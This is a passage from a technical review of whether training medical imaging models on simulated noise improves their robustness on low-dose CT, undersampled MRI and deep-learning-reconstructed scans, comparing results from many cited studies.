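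Choosing a suitable network can give some noise tolerance without lowering accuracy on good scans. Without any noise training, TransUnet had an SNR80 of 2.67, against 4.83 for U-Net, and it scored 0.022 higher on good scans. After training with 30% noisy images, the two differed by only 0.1 in SNR80. Wu and colleagues think TransUnet is less sensitive to fine-grained noise because its transformer part takes in a wider view of the image. However, SwinUnet, which is entirely a transformer, was only slightly more tolerant than U-Net, so using a transformer doesn't guarantee a large gain. *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (2025) also found that U-Net did worse than two transformer-based networks on stroke MRI with added noise. U-Net marked fewer voxels as lesion as Rician noise increased. These networks differ in several ways, and neither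 study shows whether a larger version of the same network would avoid the loss of accuracy on good scans that noise training can cause.

Another option is test-time adaptation, which leaves training unchanged and updates the network on new scans as they arrive, without labels. *A3-TTA* (2026) tested it on heart scans from several centres. Rician noise with a σ of 0.05 lowered the unadjusted model's Dice score from 69.7% to 46.7%. With adaptation, the model scored 80.1% on clean scans and 78.8% on noisy ones. The unadjusted model already performed poorly on clean scans from the new centres, which left a lot of room for improvement. Adaptation also changes the model after the hospital has checked it, so the hospital would need a way to detect adjustments that make it worse.

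### Why mixed recipes cannot isolate noise

Many MRI tools include noise among several simulated defects. A typical example is *wmh_seg* (Li, Mettenburg and colleagues, 2024), a model that outlines white matter hyperintensities (bright spots that are common in older brains). Its dataset combined 270 brain scans made at 1.5, 3 and 7 tesla with four degraded copies of each: one with noise, one with uneven brightness, one with ghosting, and one with both noise and uneven brightness. Two in five of the resulting 1,350 images therefore had added noise.

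On ordinary 1.5- and 3-tesla scans, pgs, the winner of an earlier competition on the same task, had a better Dice score than wmh_seg. On scans with simulated defects, wmh_seg was more stable, while the outlines from pgs changed significantly when images had both noise and uneven brightness. On 7-tesla scans, pgs failed badly.

wmh_seg differs from pgs in its network design and its training on 7-tesla scans, as well as its noise training. Any of these differences could explain its lower score on ordinary scans or its stability on degraded ones, so the comparison doesn't show that noise training trades accuracy on good scans for tolerance of bad ones. The result for pgs suggests that noise combined with uneven brightness was the main problem, so noise training alone might have helped very little.

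Newer work has the same limitation. *WHITE-Net*, a 2026 model for the same lesions, was trained with Rician noise alongside motion, ghosting, spikes, uneven brightness, contrast changes and several kinds of distortion. Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting the Scanner Effect in Brain MRI Segmentation*, at least checked whether each augmentation was needed. They trained a brain segmentation model without augmentation, applied each defect to validation scans and kept only the augmentations for defects that lowered the model's score. Gaussian noise lowered it, so they included noise in the final recipe with a probability of 1/6. This shows that the model was sensitive to noise, but not how much noise training contributed, because the final recipe had ten augmentations.

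Augmentations affect each other, so removing noise from a full recipe can give a different estimate of its effect than adding noise to a recipe with no augmentation. In Molinier's spine study, a model trained on CT scored 0.05 on one type of MRI with nnU-Net's defaults. Adding any one of eight new augmentations raised the score to at most 0.27, but adding all eight raised it to 0.71. A full test for wmh_seg would need four versions of the same network, trained with no defects, noise only, the other defects only, and all defects. Comparing them would measure the gain from noise with and without the other defects, on both clean and noisy scans. Training wmh_seg took 46 hours, so the three missing versions would have taken about six days.

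## Does the method help with low-dose CT?

Training on noisier images helps with low-dose CT when the lower dose greatly reduces the original model's accuracy, the finding is still visible under the noise, and the simulated noise resembles the scanner's. These conditions differ from study to study, which explains much of the disagreement between results. One model lost little accuracy after a sixteenfold cut in X-ray tube current, so noise training had little to recover. Another model's accuracy fell almost to chance, and retraining recovered most of the loss.

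### A head CT model with little to repair

Hooper, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness to Noise*, asked whether a model trained on a well-funded hospital's scans would work on scans from cheaper scanners. They collected 9,776 head CT scans, each labeled normal or abnormal. "Abnormal" covered bleeding, strokes, fractures, fluid collections and injuries outside the skull. The network processed the whole scan at once and reached an AUROC of 0.77 on 984 test scans.

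The team then simulated the same scans at 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the tube current by working backwards from the finished images. At 1/16, with about four times the noise, the AUROC fell by 0.65%, or about 0.005. Three training runs of the same network differed by about as much, so the drop could be due to chance.

The model's answers for individual patients changed more than you would expect from the AUROC. Cohen's kappa between its answers on the original and low-current scans was 0.89, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the model called about half of the scans abnormal, it changed its answer for 5 or 6% of patients.

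The simulation left out electronic noise. The original scans used 123 to 440 milliamperes, so a sixteenfold cut leaves 8 to 28, and at that level electronic noise would probably make real images worse than the simulated ones. Hooper and colleagues point out that the model did equally well, with a 0.22% drop in AUROC, when they kept the original current and used one-eighth as many X-ray views, a change that electronic noise does not affect.

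The same model failed on limited-angle scans, which record only part of the scanner's rotation and produce badly distorted images. With a quarter of the rotation, it flagged 98% of the abnormal scans but identified only 4% of the normal ones as normal. The team trained a new model on quarter-rotation scans with the same labels, and its AUROC came within 0.09% of the original model's result on full scans. This was not noise augmentation, because missing angles are not noise and the new model trained only on degraded scans. But retraining clearly helped, because the original model had failed and the images still contained the information needed to detect abnormalities.

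The model's modest baseline may explain part of its tolerance to noise. With an AUROC of 0.77, it may rely on large, obvious abnormalities and already miss the subtle ones that noise would hide. Whole-scan labels also help, because one visible finding is enough for the right answer even if noise hides others. Hooper and colleagues did not break the results down by type of abnormality, so small bleeds could have become much harder to detect without changing the average.

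### Small findings lose more

Noise hides small findings more easily than large ones, as the detectability formula from the section on training shows. Take a faint lung nodule 5 millimetres across, with a contrast equal to the noise level. At 1-millimetre resolution it fills about 65 voxels, so its detectability d is about 8. With four times the noise, d falls to 2, and even a perfect reader who knew where to look could not exceed an AUROC of 0.92. A bleed 30 millimetres across with the same contrast fills about 14,000 voxels. The same increase in noise lowers its d from 119 to 30, so it is still obvious. Neighbouring voxels in real CT images share some of their noise, so averaging helps less than this calculation assumes, but large findings still tolerate noise better than small ones.

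Real scans show the same pattern. HealthDay's *Sensitivity Reduced on Low-Dose Pediatric CT Scans for Small Lung Nodules* (2024) describes a study by Russell Hardie and colleagues of 73 young patients who each had a standard-dose and a low-dose chest CT during the same visit. Two publicly available nodule detectors, both trained on adults, found fewer of the small nodules on the low-dose scans, and the drop was greater for nodules under 5 millimetres, according to Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans*. The use of adult training data affected both scans of each pair, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

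The results for organ outlining are similar. When Li and colleagues lowered the simulated dose, the software sometimes failed to outline the first lumbar vertebra, but it almost always produced outlines of larger organs.

For small nodules, however, thick slices can be a bigger problem than noise. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) ran an off-the-shelf nodule detector on 21 chest scans with 126 nodules. The detector found 57 nodules on the original scans, 53 at the milder simulated dose cut and 52 at the stronger one. It found only 33 when Soliman averaged neighbouring slices to imitate 5-millimetre slices, which blend a small nodule with the lung around it. For this detector, perfect tolerance of the added noise would have recovered five nodules, compared with 24 for perfect tolerance of thick slices.

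These figures are rough. Soliman added independent Gaussian noise to the finished images, and this noise lacks the grain and streaks of real low-dose CT. The paper describes the dose levels both as 25% and 50% of the original dose and as reductions of 25% and 50%, so the true noise levels are unclear. The detector's training scans came from the same public collection as the test scans, and the two sets may overlap.

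### A coarse task can still fail

A model can miss even a large, visible target. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness of a Deep Neural Network-based Multi-class*, trained a small network to sort CT slices into four body regions: brain and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and legs and feet. It sorted ordinary test images almost perfectly. The team then scanned a life-size plastic phantom 150 times at the same position in each region, which would be unethical with a patient, and counted how often noise changed the network's answer.

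At a dose setting of 200 milliampere-seconds (mAs), the hospital's usual choice for high-quality scans, noise changed about 1% of the network's answers for the chest and for the brain and neck, and none for the abdomen or the legs and feet. At 25 mAs, where noise is 2.8 times as strong, it changed 57% of the answers for the chest, 29% for the legs and feet, 18% for the brain and neck, and none for the abdomen. Most people could tell a noisy chest slice from an abdomen slice, so the image still had enough information to identify the region, and the network failed to use it.

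In this experiment, Peng and colleagues also compared simulated noise with real noise. They measured the texture and strength of the noise in 20 repeated scans, then used these measurements to generate 1,000 noisy images per region at each dose. For the chest at 25 mAs, simulated noise changed 60% of the answers and real noise changed 57%. They found no statistically significant difference between the two for any region at either dose they compared.

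Tolerance also depended on chance. When the team trained the same network 100 times with identical data and settings, all versions performed well on ordinary images, but 14 changed some of their answers at 25 mAs. A developer could therefore solve the problem for this task by training several networks and choosing a tolerant one, without adding noise.

Peng and colleagues instead trained selectively on noise. They generated noisy images, added those that changed the network's answer to the training set, and retrained. After one round, the share of changed answers for the chest at 25 mAs fell from 57% to 15%, and after two rounds it was zero for every region. They measured this on real scans, which is a strength, but the scans were of the same four phantom slices they had used to generate the training noise, so the result does not show that the repair would work on other slices or on patients.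 They also warn that a network that identifies body regions probably relies on the size and shape of the body, and that their findings may not apply to lung nodules.

### Retraining nodule classifiers at lower doses

Ahmadyar, Kamali-Asl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated pulmonary nodule classification from low-dose CT images using ERBNet*, report a much larger loss and a much larger gain in accuracy. Their network takes a 64-millimetre cube around a suspicious spot and decides whether the spot is a nodule or something else, such as a blood vessel or a scar. They tested it on 400 nodules and 400 other spots, so guessing would score 50%. Trained on full-dose images, the network was right 97% of the time at full dose but only about 60% of the time on simulated low-dose images.

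The team then trained a separate network for each dose. Accuracy was 90.0% at 10% of the dose, 91.1% at 20%, 92.7% at 40% and 93.8% at 60%. At 10% of the dose, retraining recovered 30 of the 37 points lost. The noise may have destroyed the information needed to recover the other 7.

The simulation probably exaggerated how much the model's performance dropped before retraining. A real scan at 60% of the dose has only about 29% more noise than a full-dose scan. But Ahmadyar and colleagues assumed that 10,000 photons enter along each ray at full dose, or 6,000 at 60%. With 6,000 photons, a ray through about 20 centimetres of water would have an error of 9.5%, compared with 2.3% if 100,000 photons entered. They also added this noise to scans that were already noisy. Retraining clearly helps with such images, but a hospital that cuts its dose by 40% should not expect a model that scores 97% to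 drop to 60%.

Separate networks also require the hospital to know each scan's dose and switch models to match. As an alternative, the team used an ensemble, a weighted average of the five networks' predictions, which scored 95.0% on a mixture of doses. The team chose the weights by trying thousands of random combinations on a test set, which may have inflated that score. Ordinary noise augmentation would train one network on all the doses, with no need for switching or weights.

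Tests on real low-dose scans show a smaller gain. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of making standard chest scans look low-dose, then used the altered scans to train classifiers that separate probably malignant nodules from the rest. The classifiers used measurements of the size, shape and texture of nodules that radiologists had already outlined. The researchers used half of the 315 real low-dose scans to choose the best classifier and its cut-off, and tested on the other half.

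| Training scans | AUROC, half used for choosing | AUROC, test half | Sensitivity, test half | Specificity, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-dose, unchanged | 0.863 | 0.789 | 57% | 92% |
| Noise added by working backwards from the image | 0.844 | 0.844 | 66% | 88% |
| Network imitating the raw-data method | 0.843 | 0.859 | 68% | 89% |
| CycleGAN | 0.854 | 0.861 | 74% | 86% |

On the test half, training on any of the three kinds of simulated low-dose scan raised the AUROC, by 0.055 to 0.072. On the other half, also real low-dose scans, the classifier trained on unchanged scans did slightly better than the three trained on simulated ones. The low-dose scans contain only 69 probably malignant nodules, or about 35 per half, so the rise in sensitivity from 57% to 74% amounts to about six nodules. Some of that rise also comes from the classifier flagging nodules more readily, since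 specificity fell by 6 points. The CycleGAN had a further advantage because it learned what low-dose scans look like from all 315 of them, including the test scans, though without their labels.

A small gain makes sense here because the only two measurements that every version of the classifier relied on were the nodule's length and roundness, and noise hardly changes these once someone has drawn the outline. Noise can do more harm to a detector that has to find the nodule by itself.

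### Which noise to train with

Training a model on one kind of noise does not always make it tolerate that noise. In *No Surprises*, Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020) trained a nodule detector on 6,488 chest CT scans. The detector's first network proposes candidates and its second rejects false alarms, and the team added noise only when training the second. They trained one version with Poisson noise and another with adversarial noise, which a search algorithm adjusts step by step to mislead the network as much as possible.

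The table compares the two with a version trained without added noise. The first column of results gives the average share of nodules found at seven false-alarm rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. The other columns give the network's average confidence on images of real nodules, which should be close to 1.

| Training noise | Nodules found, 272 screening scans | Confidence, no added noise | Confidence, strong Poisson noise | Confidence, adversarial noise |
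|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Poisson | 86.3% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial | 85.6% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Strong Poisson noise lowered the untreated network's confidence by 0.08, and training with Poisson noise recovered only 0.02. Adversarial training prevented the drop completely. Bishop's linear approximation suggests one reason. Random noise spreads over all 262,144 voxels of the 64 × 64 × 64 image, and most of its effects on the output cancel out. A perturbation of the same overall size that pushes every voxel in the most harmful direction changes the output about 512 times as much (the square root of the number of voxels). Adversarial training therefore directly corrects the network's steepest responses, which random noise rarely triggers.

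Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean a network finds more nodules, though, because a nodule that scores 0.78 still counts as found at a cut-off of 0.5. The adversarially trained network was also more confident on healthy lung, at 0.19 against 0.14, so its higher nodule scores may partly come from scoring everything higher.

The two methods rank differently on real scans. Poisson training did slightly better than adversarial training on 272 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, which Liu, Setio and colleagues call a clean benchmark although the scans are low-dose. On 174 harder scans from a private collection, Poisson training raised the share of nodules found from 88.9% to 92.0%, and adversarial training raised it to 90.1%. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so none of these differences is firm. Some of the training scans also came from the screening trial, so the network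 trained without either method had less to gain.

The team's Poisson noise was independent from voxel to voxel, unlike real CT noise. Physics-based augmentation is meant to reduce this mismatch by simulating how changes in scan settings affect the image. Omigbodun, Noo and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of physics-based data augmentation on the generalizability of deep neural*, applied it to the same task, rejecting false alarms among nodule candidates. *A novel physics-based data augmentation approach for improved robust deep learning* (2021) applied the idea to low-dose scans and hypothesized that realistic variation in image quality would make a network more robust than geometric changes to the training images would.

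A direct test compares three versions of the same network, trained without added noise, with independent noise and with realistic noise. Farhangi and Mostofa set up this comparison in *Physics-Informed Data Augmentation (PIDA) to simulate low dose CT scans*, training on high-dose scans only and testing on high-, standard- and low-dose scans. Their realistic noise starts from the noise power spectrum, which records how strong the noise is at each spatial frequency, or level of detail. The program gives each frequency the right strength and a random phase, then converts the result into an image, so the grain has the right coarseness. The project's description reports better robustness across doses but gives no scores. The method assumes that the noise looks the same in every direction, so it cannot produce the sideways streaks that appear at the shoulders.

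The program also varies the reconstruction kernel, the filter that affects a CT image's sharpness and noise texture. The choice of kernel can matter as much as dose. *CT Kernels Determine AI Accuracy in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a 2025 study of low-dose screening in which a medium-soft kernel improved an AI system's sensitivity and a sharp kernel reduced it. If developers simulate the right dose with the wrong kernel, the model trains on noise with the wrong texture.

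Noise training also has to be applied to the part of the system that fails. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* tested a commercial-style pipeline on a chest phantom with artificial nodules. Most of the solid nodules the program missed lay outside the area it recognised as lung, so a more noise-tolerant nodule classifier would not have received them. At the lowest dose, with the standard reconstruction method, the program raised no false alarms, compared with about four at the highest dose. The drop may only mean that the program marks fewer spots of any kind when the image is noisy, not that it has become more accurate.

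## Does noise training prepare a model for the other defects of fast scans?

Noise training only partly prepares a model for the other defects of fast scans. It can help with defects that mainly spoil fine detail, as noise does, but it gives little protection against the ghosts that appear when a scanner skips k-space lines. Training on undersampled scans, made by removing part of the k-space data, deals with ghosts more directly. Many hospitals now use deep-learning reconstruction, which hides the noise but can introduce errors that are harder to see.

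### A four-pixel scan

A row of four pixels can show how the defects differ. The second pixel has a brightness of 8 and the others are 0. The Fourier transform of this row gives the k-space values 8, −8i, −8 and 8i, where i marks the imaginary channel. The first value is the total brightness. The third measures the finest detail the row can hold, the alternation from one pixel to the next. The table shows the brightness a computer would calculate for each pixel after four treatments of k-space, with missing values set to zero.

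| Change to k-space | Brightness of the four pixels |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 8, 0, 0 |
| Second and fourth values skipped (R = 2) | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
| Third value, the finest detail, missing | 2, 6, 2, 2 |
| Random errors of 1, 1, −1 and 2 added | 0.8, 8.5, 0.8, 0.6 |

Skipping every other value makes the bright pixel half as bright and creates an equally bright ghost two pixels away. Leaving out the finest detail blurs the bright pixel into its neighbours. Noise adds a small error to every pixel but does not move the bright one.

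Noise also differs from one scan to the next, so averaging many scans removes most of it. The ghost and the blur come from the anatomy, so they are the same in every repetition, and they double in intensity if the bright pixel becomes twice as bright. A network trained with noise learns to average neighbouring pixels, which does not remove a ghost, because the ghost of a lesion is as large and as smooth as the lesion.

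Real scanners compare the signals from several coils to tell the two positions apart, as in the earlier g-factor example, so most ghosts in hospital images are faint. Some scans skip k-space data at random, which breaks the ghosts up into a haze that looks more like noise but still depends on the anatomy.

Deep-learning reconstruction uses a network to estimate the missing data. The row 0, 0, 0, 8 has the same first and third k-space values as the row 0, 8, 0, 0. No method can tell from those two values alone whether the bright pixel is the second or the fourth, so a network places it wherever its training scans make more likely. Using several coils and fully recording the centre of k-space remove much of this ambiguity, but less of it as acceleration rises. Where ambiguity remains, the reconstructed image can look flawless and match all the recorded data, yet have a lesion missing or in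 the wrong place.

### Early evidence from photographs

Researchers first used ordinary photographs to study whether training on one defect helps with others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), they trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, using photographs from 16 categories, and tested it on the others. Training on one distortion helped slightly with another in a few cases and did harm in others. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount from a flat range, did little better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true. Another network, trained on eight distortions at once, did well on all of them, but its accuracy was only 11 to 14% on a kind of noise left out of its training, where guessing would give about 6%.

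Gaussian and Rician noise are much more alike than those two, and nearly identical at high SNR, so the result does not rule out transfer between them. It does show that a model described as "robust to noise" can be robust only to the noise from one particular simulator.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation based on frequency. In photographs, as in scans, most of the signal is in the low frequencies at the centre of k-space, which carry the broad shapes. Fine detail is much weaker and sits at the edges. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the broad shapes.

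To test this, the team added one wave pattern at a time to small photographs and measured each network's error rate. The network trained without noise was sensitive to almost every frequency except the lowest. Noise training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. When the team added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the network trained without noise made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. This fits earlier findings that noise training helped with noise and many kinds of blur but hurt performance on images with fog or changes in contrast.

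Applied to MRI, this explanation predicts that noise training should help when the outer part of k-space is missing, because the network already relies on the centre. It also suggests that noise training could make a model worse at handling a bias field, which changes slowly across the image. It makes no clear prediction for aliasing, because the skipped lines lie at many frequencies.

Yin and colleagues also found a limit to their explanation when they trained a network on "fog noise", which has the same average strength as fog at every frequency but random structure. Accuracy on the fog effect itself fell from 96% to 91% for the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% for the heaviest. Matching the frequencies of a defect is therefore not enough if its structure is different. The same objection applies to preparing a model for ghosts by adding noise, however carefully the developer shapes the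 noise.

Later work mostly kept the frequency explanation and looked for ways around the trade-off. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that discouraging a network from using fine detail can considerably lower its accuracy on clean images, and that tolerance of low-frequency defects is harder to train. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), combining ordinary augmentations with added wave patterns made a network much less sensitive at all frequencies. On medical images, Di Salvo and colleagues found that training on simulated defects also helped a classifier with kinds of defect it had never seen, but less than half as much as with the kinds it was trained on.

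### Equal damage, different errors

The scaphoid study by Lin and colleagues shows why one kind of training is unlikely to prepare a model for every defect. They used PSNR to measure how much each degraded radiograph differed from the original, so we can compare defects that changed the image by about the same amount.

| Defect | PSNR (decibels) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
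| Noise, σ = 4 | 36.1 | 84% | 80% | 88% |
| Blur, σ = 2.5 pixels | 35.5 | 73% | 65% | 86% |
| JPEG compression, setting 70 | 36.7 | 86% | 87% | 82% |

Blur reduced accuracy by nearly 12 points more than noise did, although the two changed the pixels by a similar amount. Blur removes thin, sharp features such as fracture lines. The frequency explanation is less reassuring here than it is for photographs, because a network can learn to recognise a plane from its outline when the detail is gone, but a hairline fracture may have no broad shape to recognise.

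Different defects can also cause opposite errors. Noise and blur mostly caused false alarms, while CLAHE, a common contrast enhancement that brings out local detail for human readers, made the model miss fractures. At the strongest CLAHE setting, recall fell from 91% to 54% while precision rose slightly to 94%. A developer who lowered the model's cut-off to catch those missed fractures would get even more false alarms on noisy or blurred images. Lin and colleagues did not train a version of the classifier with noise, so their results don't show how much noise training would help with blur. They suggest training on blur, noise and CLAHE together.

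Vaish and colleagues come closer to testing whether noise training transfers to other defects, because nnU-Net's default augmentations include Gaussian noise. They simulated 14 changes to heart and prostate scans. The default augmentations worked well on changes that resembled one of them, such as rotation, scaling and altered contrast, but did not fully cope with skipped k-space data, ghosting, motion, smoothing, bias fields or radio-frequency spikes. Including noise in training therefore did not fully protect the model against the other defects of fast scans.

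Adding MixUp (blended pairs of scans) and AFA (faint wave patterns) improved the results on all of these changes, with the largest gains at the strongest settings. For the left ventricle, the average Dice score on degraded scans rose from 0.785 to 0.855. The standard deviation between scans fell from 0.24 to 0.14, which suggests fewer complete failures. Neither method closely imitates an MRI defect, although a blend of two patients' scans looks a little like an image with ghosting. AFA needs about twice the computation per training step, while MixUp adds almost none.

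A third method, CutMix, pastes a patch of one scan into another. It did not help with the simulated changes to heart scans, where Dice was 0.799 with it and 0.801 without. But on prostate scans from a different collection, CutMix raised Dice from 0.705 to 0.772, compared with 0.737 for MixUp and 0.718 for AFA. A model can become better at handling scans from new hospitals without becoming more tolerant of degraded images, so the two need separate tests.

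### Training on undersampled scans

The direct way to prepare a model for skipped k-space is to delete k-space lines from the training scans, as researchers do to simulate fast scans for testing. A program keeps a small block of lines at the centre and removes a random selection of the others. Each scan keeps its original outline or label. Developers who have only finished images can calculate k-space from them, but this data lacks the phase and coil effects of a real recording.

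In *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling*, Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues (2026) used this augmentation on breast MRI. They degraded training scans with probability 0.3, at R = 2 or R = 4, and tested the networks at up to R = 48. The main test used 63 examinations with outlined cancers, from a collection that includes recorded k-space data. One network took ordinary magnitude images as input. A hybrid network processed the k-space data, converted the result into an image, and outlined the lesion.

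| Test condition | Dice, image network | Dice, hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| R = 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| R = 16 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Full scan, noise at −5 decibels | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Full scan, noise at −10 decibels | 0.11 | 0.41 |

At R = 4, within the training range, both networks kept most of their accuracy. At R = 16, the image network missed the lesion entirely in 73% of patients, and at R = 32 and above, it did so in all of them. This looks like the rule for noise levels, that training helps up to about the strongest degradation it includes, but the study cannot confirm that the rule also holds for undersampling. Every network had the same augmentation, so none was trained without undersampling for comparison. R = 16 also leaves much less information about a small lesion, since it keeps only about 20 of the 320 lines in full k-space.

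The noise results concern the reverse question of whether training on undersampled scans prepares a model for noise. This training did not make the image network tolerant of heavy noise. The hybrid network did much better with the same augmentation, so the difference must come from its design. Averaged over all of k-space, noise at −10 decibels has ten times the power of the signal. But most of the signal sits in the centre, where it still stands out, and a network that works on k-space can learn to favour that part. The hybrid needs about nine times as much computation.

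Rotkopf and colleagues combined the coils' signals into one before removing lines, so neither network could use differences between coils to fill in the missing data. In that respect, the test was harsher than a hospital scan. They also removed straight lines from data that the scanner had recorded along spokes, which no real fast scan would do.

A knee study got much better results at high acceleration. In *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*, Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025) trained networks to outline bones and cartilage, separately for each acceleration factor. The simplest method replaced the missing data with zeros and fed the resulting image to a standard nnU-Net-style network. On 29 test scans, its Dice score was 0.943 for full scans, 0.936 at R = 16, 0.930 at R = 32 and 0.901 at R = 128. On a second collection, which outlined only cartilage and the meniscus,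 the score fell from 0.854 to 0.837 at R = 16.

Bones are far larger than most breast tumours, and their outlines depend mostly on the centre of k-space. The knee scans were also three-dimensional, which allows k-space samples to be skipped in two directions and spreads the aliasing more evenly. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. But the knee networks, unlike the breast networks, had also been trained at the same acceleration used in the test. Matched training also restored the performance of Hooper and colleagues' head CT model on quarter-rotation scans.

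Better-looking images did not lead to better outlines in the knee study. Morshuis and colleagues compared seven methods, most of which reconstructed the image before or while outlining it, and found no positive correlation between an image's PSNR and its Dice score. At R = 8, one method's intermediate images had an SSIM of only 0.48, against 0.86 for the zero-filled images, yet its Dice score was almost the same, 0.937 against 0.938. Methods whose reconstructions had to agree with the recorded k-space data did best on most tests, but the gains were small, at most about 0.01 in Dice. For this task, matching the training to the scan therefore mattered more than repairing the image.

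Training can also vary which parts of k-space the scanner records. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025), in *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, compared this with image noise. Their networks reconstruct brain images at R = 4 and do not outline or classify anything. During training, they moved the recorded k-space positions at random, moved them in the way that most harmed the network, or added Gaussian noise to the image. They tested the networks on a different collection, recorded at low field. The table shows the change in PSNR compared with the same network trained without any of these, when the scan pattern was fixed in advance.

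| Scan pattern and network | Image noise | Random shifts | Worst-case shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, U-Net | −1.50 | −0.46 | +0.10 |
| Straight lines, transformer | −0.36 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Spokes, U-Net | +0.58 | +0.57 | +0.41 |
| Spokes, transformer | −0.13 | +0.01 | −0.15 |

Wattad and colleagues conclude that shifting the k-space positions prepares a model better for new scanners, but their results support a weaker claim. Image noise clearly did harm with straight lines, but it worked as well as the shifts for the U-Net with spokes. Random shifts also lowered one score by almost half a decibel, and most of the gains are smaller than the variation between images. PSNR may also put noise training at a disadvantage here, because the reference images come from a low-field scanner and contain noise themselves, so a network that removes noise produces images that differ more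 from them. The results are a reason not to assume that added noise is harmless on a new scanner, but they provide little evidence about segmentation or diagnosis.

### Scans made with deep-learning reconstruction

Neural networks now clean a growing number of hospital scans before they reach the model, which allows faster scanning. Lyo and colleagues found that this cut scan time by about half across routine scans of the head, neck and spine. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial product cut scan time by 75% at fourfold acceleration, and that five readers rated 95% of the reconstructed scans at least 4 out of 5.

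Readers' ratings are a weak guide to whether the image is still correct. The four neuroradiologists in Lyo's study hardly agreed, and one compared some of the choices to "splitting hairs". They also noticed different artifacts in the fast scans and, in some, a fainter boundary between grey and white matter. Many segmentation models depend on that boundary.

*Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026) measured diagnosis as well as image appearance. The study discarded part of the raw data from 120 patients to simulate faster scans, then used a network to reconstruct the images. At sixfold acceleration (R = 6), a scan of 3 to 9 minutes would take 33 to 87 seconds. Eight radiologists rated the fast images as slightly less noisy than the originals, but their AUROC for finding significant cancer fell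 from 0.86 on the originals to 0.82 at R = 3 and 0.80 at R = 6. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though with only 25 cancers in the study, a real loss of that size would be hard to confirm. When the radiologists could also see other, unaccelerated images, the drop was smaller, from 0.88 to 0.85.

Image-quality scores such as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) can miss the worst errors. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies and calculated that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, equivalent to a cube with sides of less than 5 millimetres, changes the whole scan's PSNR by only about 0.03 decibels. They found just 18 studies that recorded both an image-quality score and a reader assessment on the same data. Their work establishes the danger in principle, but they did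 not try to estimate how often reconstruction erases a lesion in practice, so its frequency is unknown.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison for automatic measurements in *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI*. They scanned ten volunteers with a full protocol of 9 minutes 16 seconds and with faster ones of about 4 and 2 minutes, and reconstructed the fast scans with and without deep learning. They then measured several volumes with FastSurfer, a program that outlines 95 brain regions. The average volume of the hippocampus (a region important for memory), relative to head size, was 5.88 on the full scan and 5.87 on the 2-minute scan with deep-learning reconstruction. It was 5.90 on the 2-minute scan without it, so FastSurfer's average changed little on the rougher images too. The largest relative difference was in white matter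 hypointensities, small dark spots linked to damaged tissue. Their volume was 8% higher than on the full scan when the 2-minute scan was reconstructed without deep learning, and 5% higher with it.

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test could not have detected small ones. Kang and colleagues scanned 22 patients twice but compared the two sets of volumes as if they came from different people. The size of the hippocampus varies so much from person to person that this comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 14% or more. The averages are close enough to suggest that the volumes agree for groups of patients, but they do not show that a doctor could follow one patient's shrinking hippocampus by comparing an old slow scan with a new fast one.

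Agreement may also depend on the reconstruction method. *Enhancing and Accelerating Brain MRI through Deep Learning Reconstruction* (2025) compared brain outlines from accelerated scans of six people, at R = 5 to R = 20, with outlines from their full scans. The match was better, especially in the cortex, when the network could also use an earlier scan of the same person. This fits the four-pixel example, because the earlier scan supplies information that the fast scan did not record. However, a network that relies on an old scan could hide changes that have happened since.

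None of these studies trained a model with Rician noise and then tested it on scans from deep-learning reconstruction. The training may not suit such scans, because they often have less visible noise than ordinary ones and the remaining noise no longer follows the Rician distribution. It could still help, because it makes a model depend less on the fine texture that an overly smooth reconstruction removes. Noise training would not help with a lesion that the reconstruction has erased, and a model has no way to recognise a convincing false lesion that the reconstruction has added.

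The missing experiment would not be difficult. Kang's volunteers had the same scan at three speeds, with and without deep-learning reconstruction. A developer could train two copies of one segmentation network, one with Rician noise and one without, and run both on all five versions of each scan. Comparing each outline with the one a person drew on the slow scan would show whether noise training helps only on the fast scans that still look noisy, or also on the cleaned ones. Testing for missed or invented lesions would require patients who have lesions, and many more than ten of them.

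## Do gains on simulated noise carry over to real low-quality scans?

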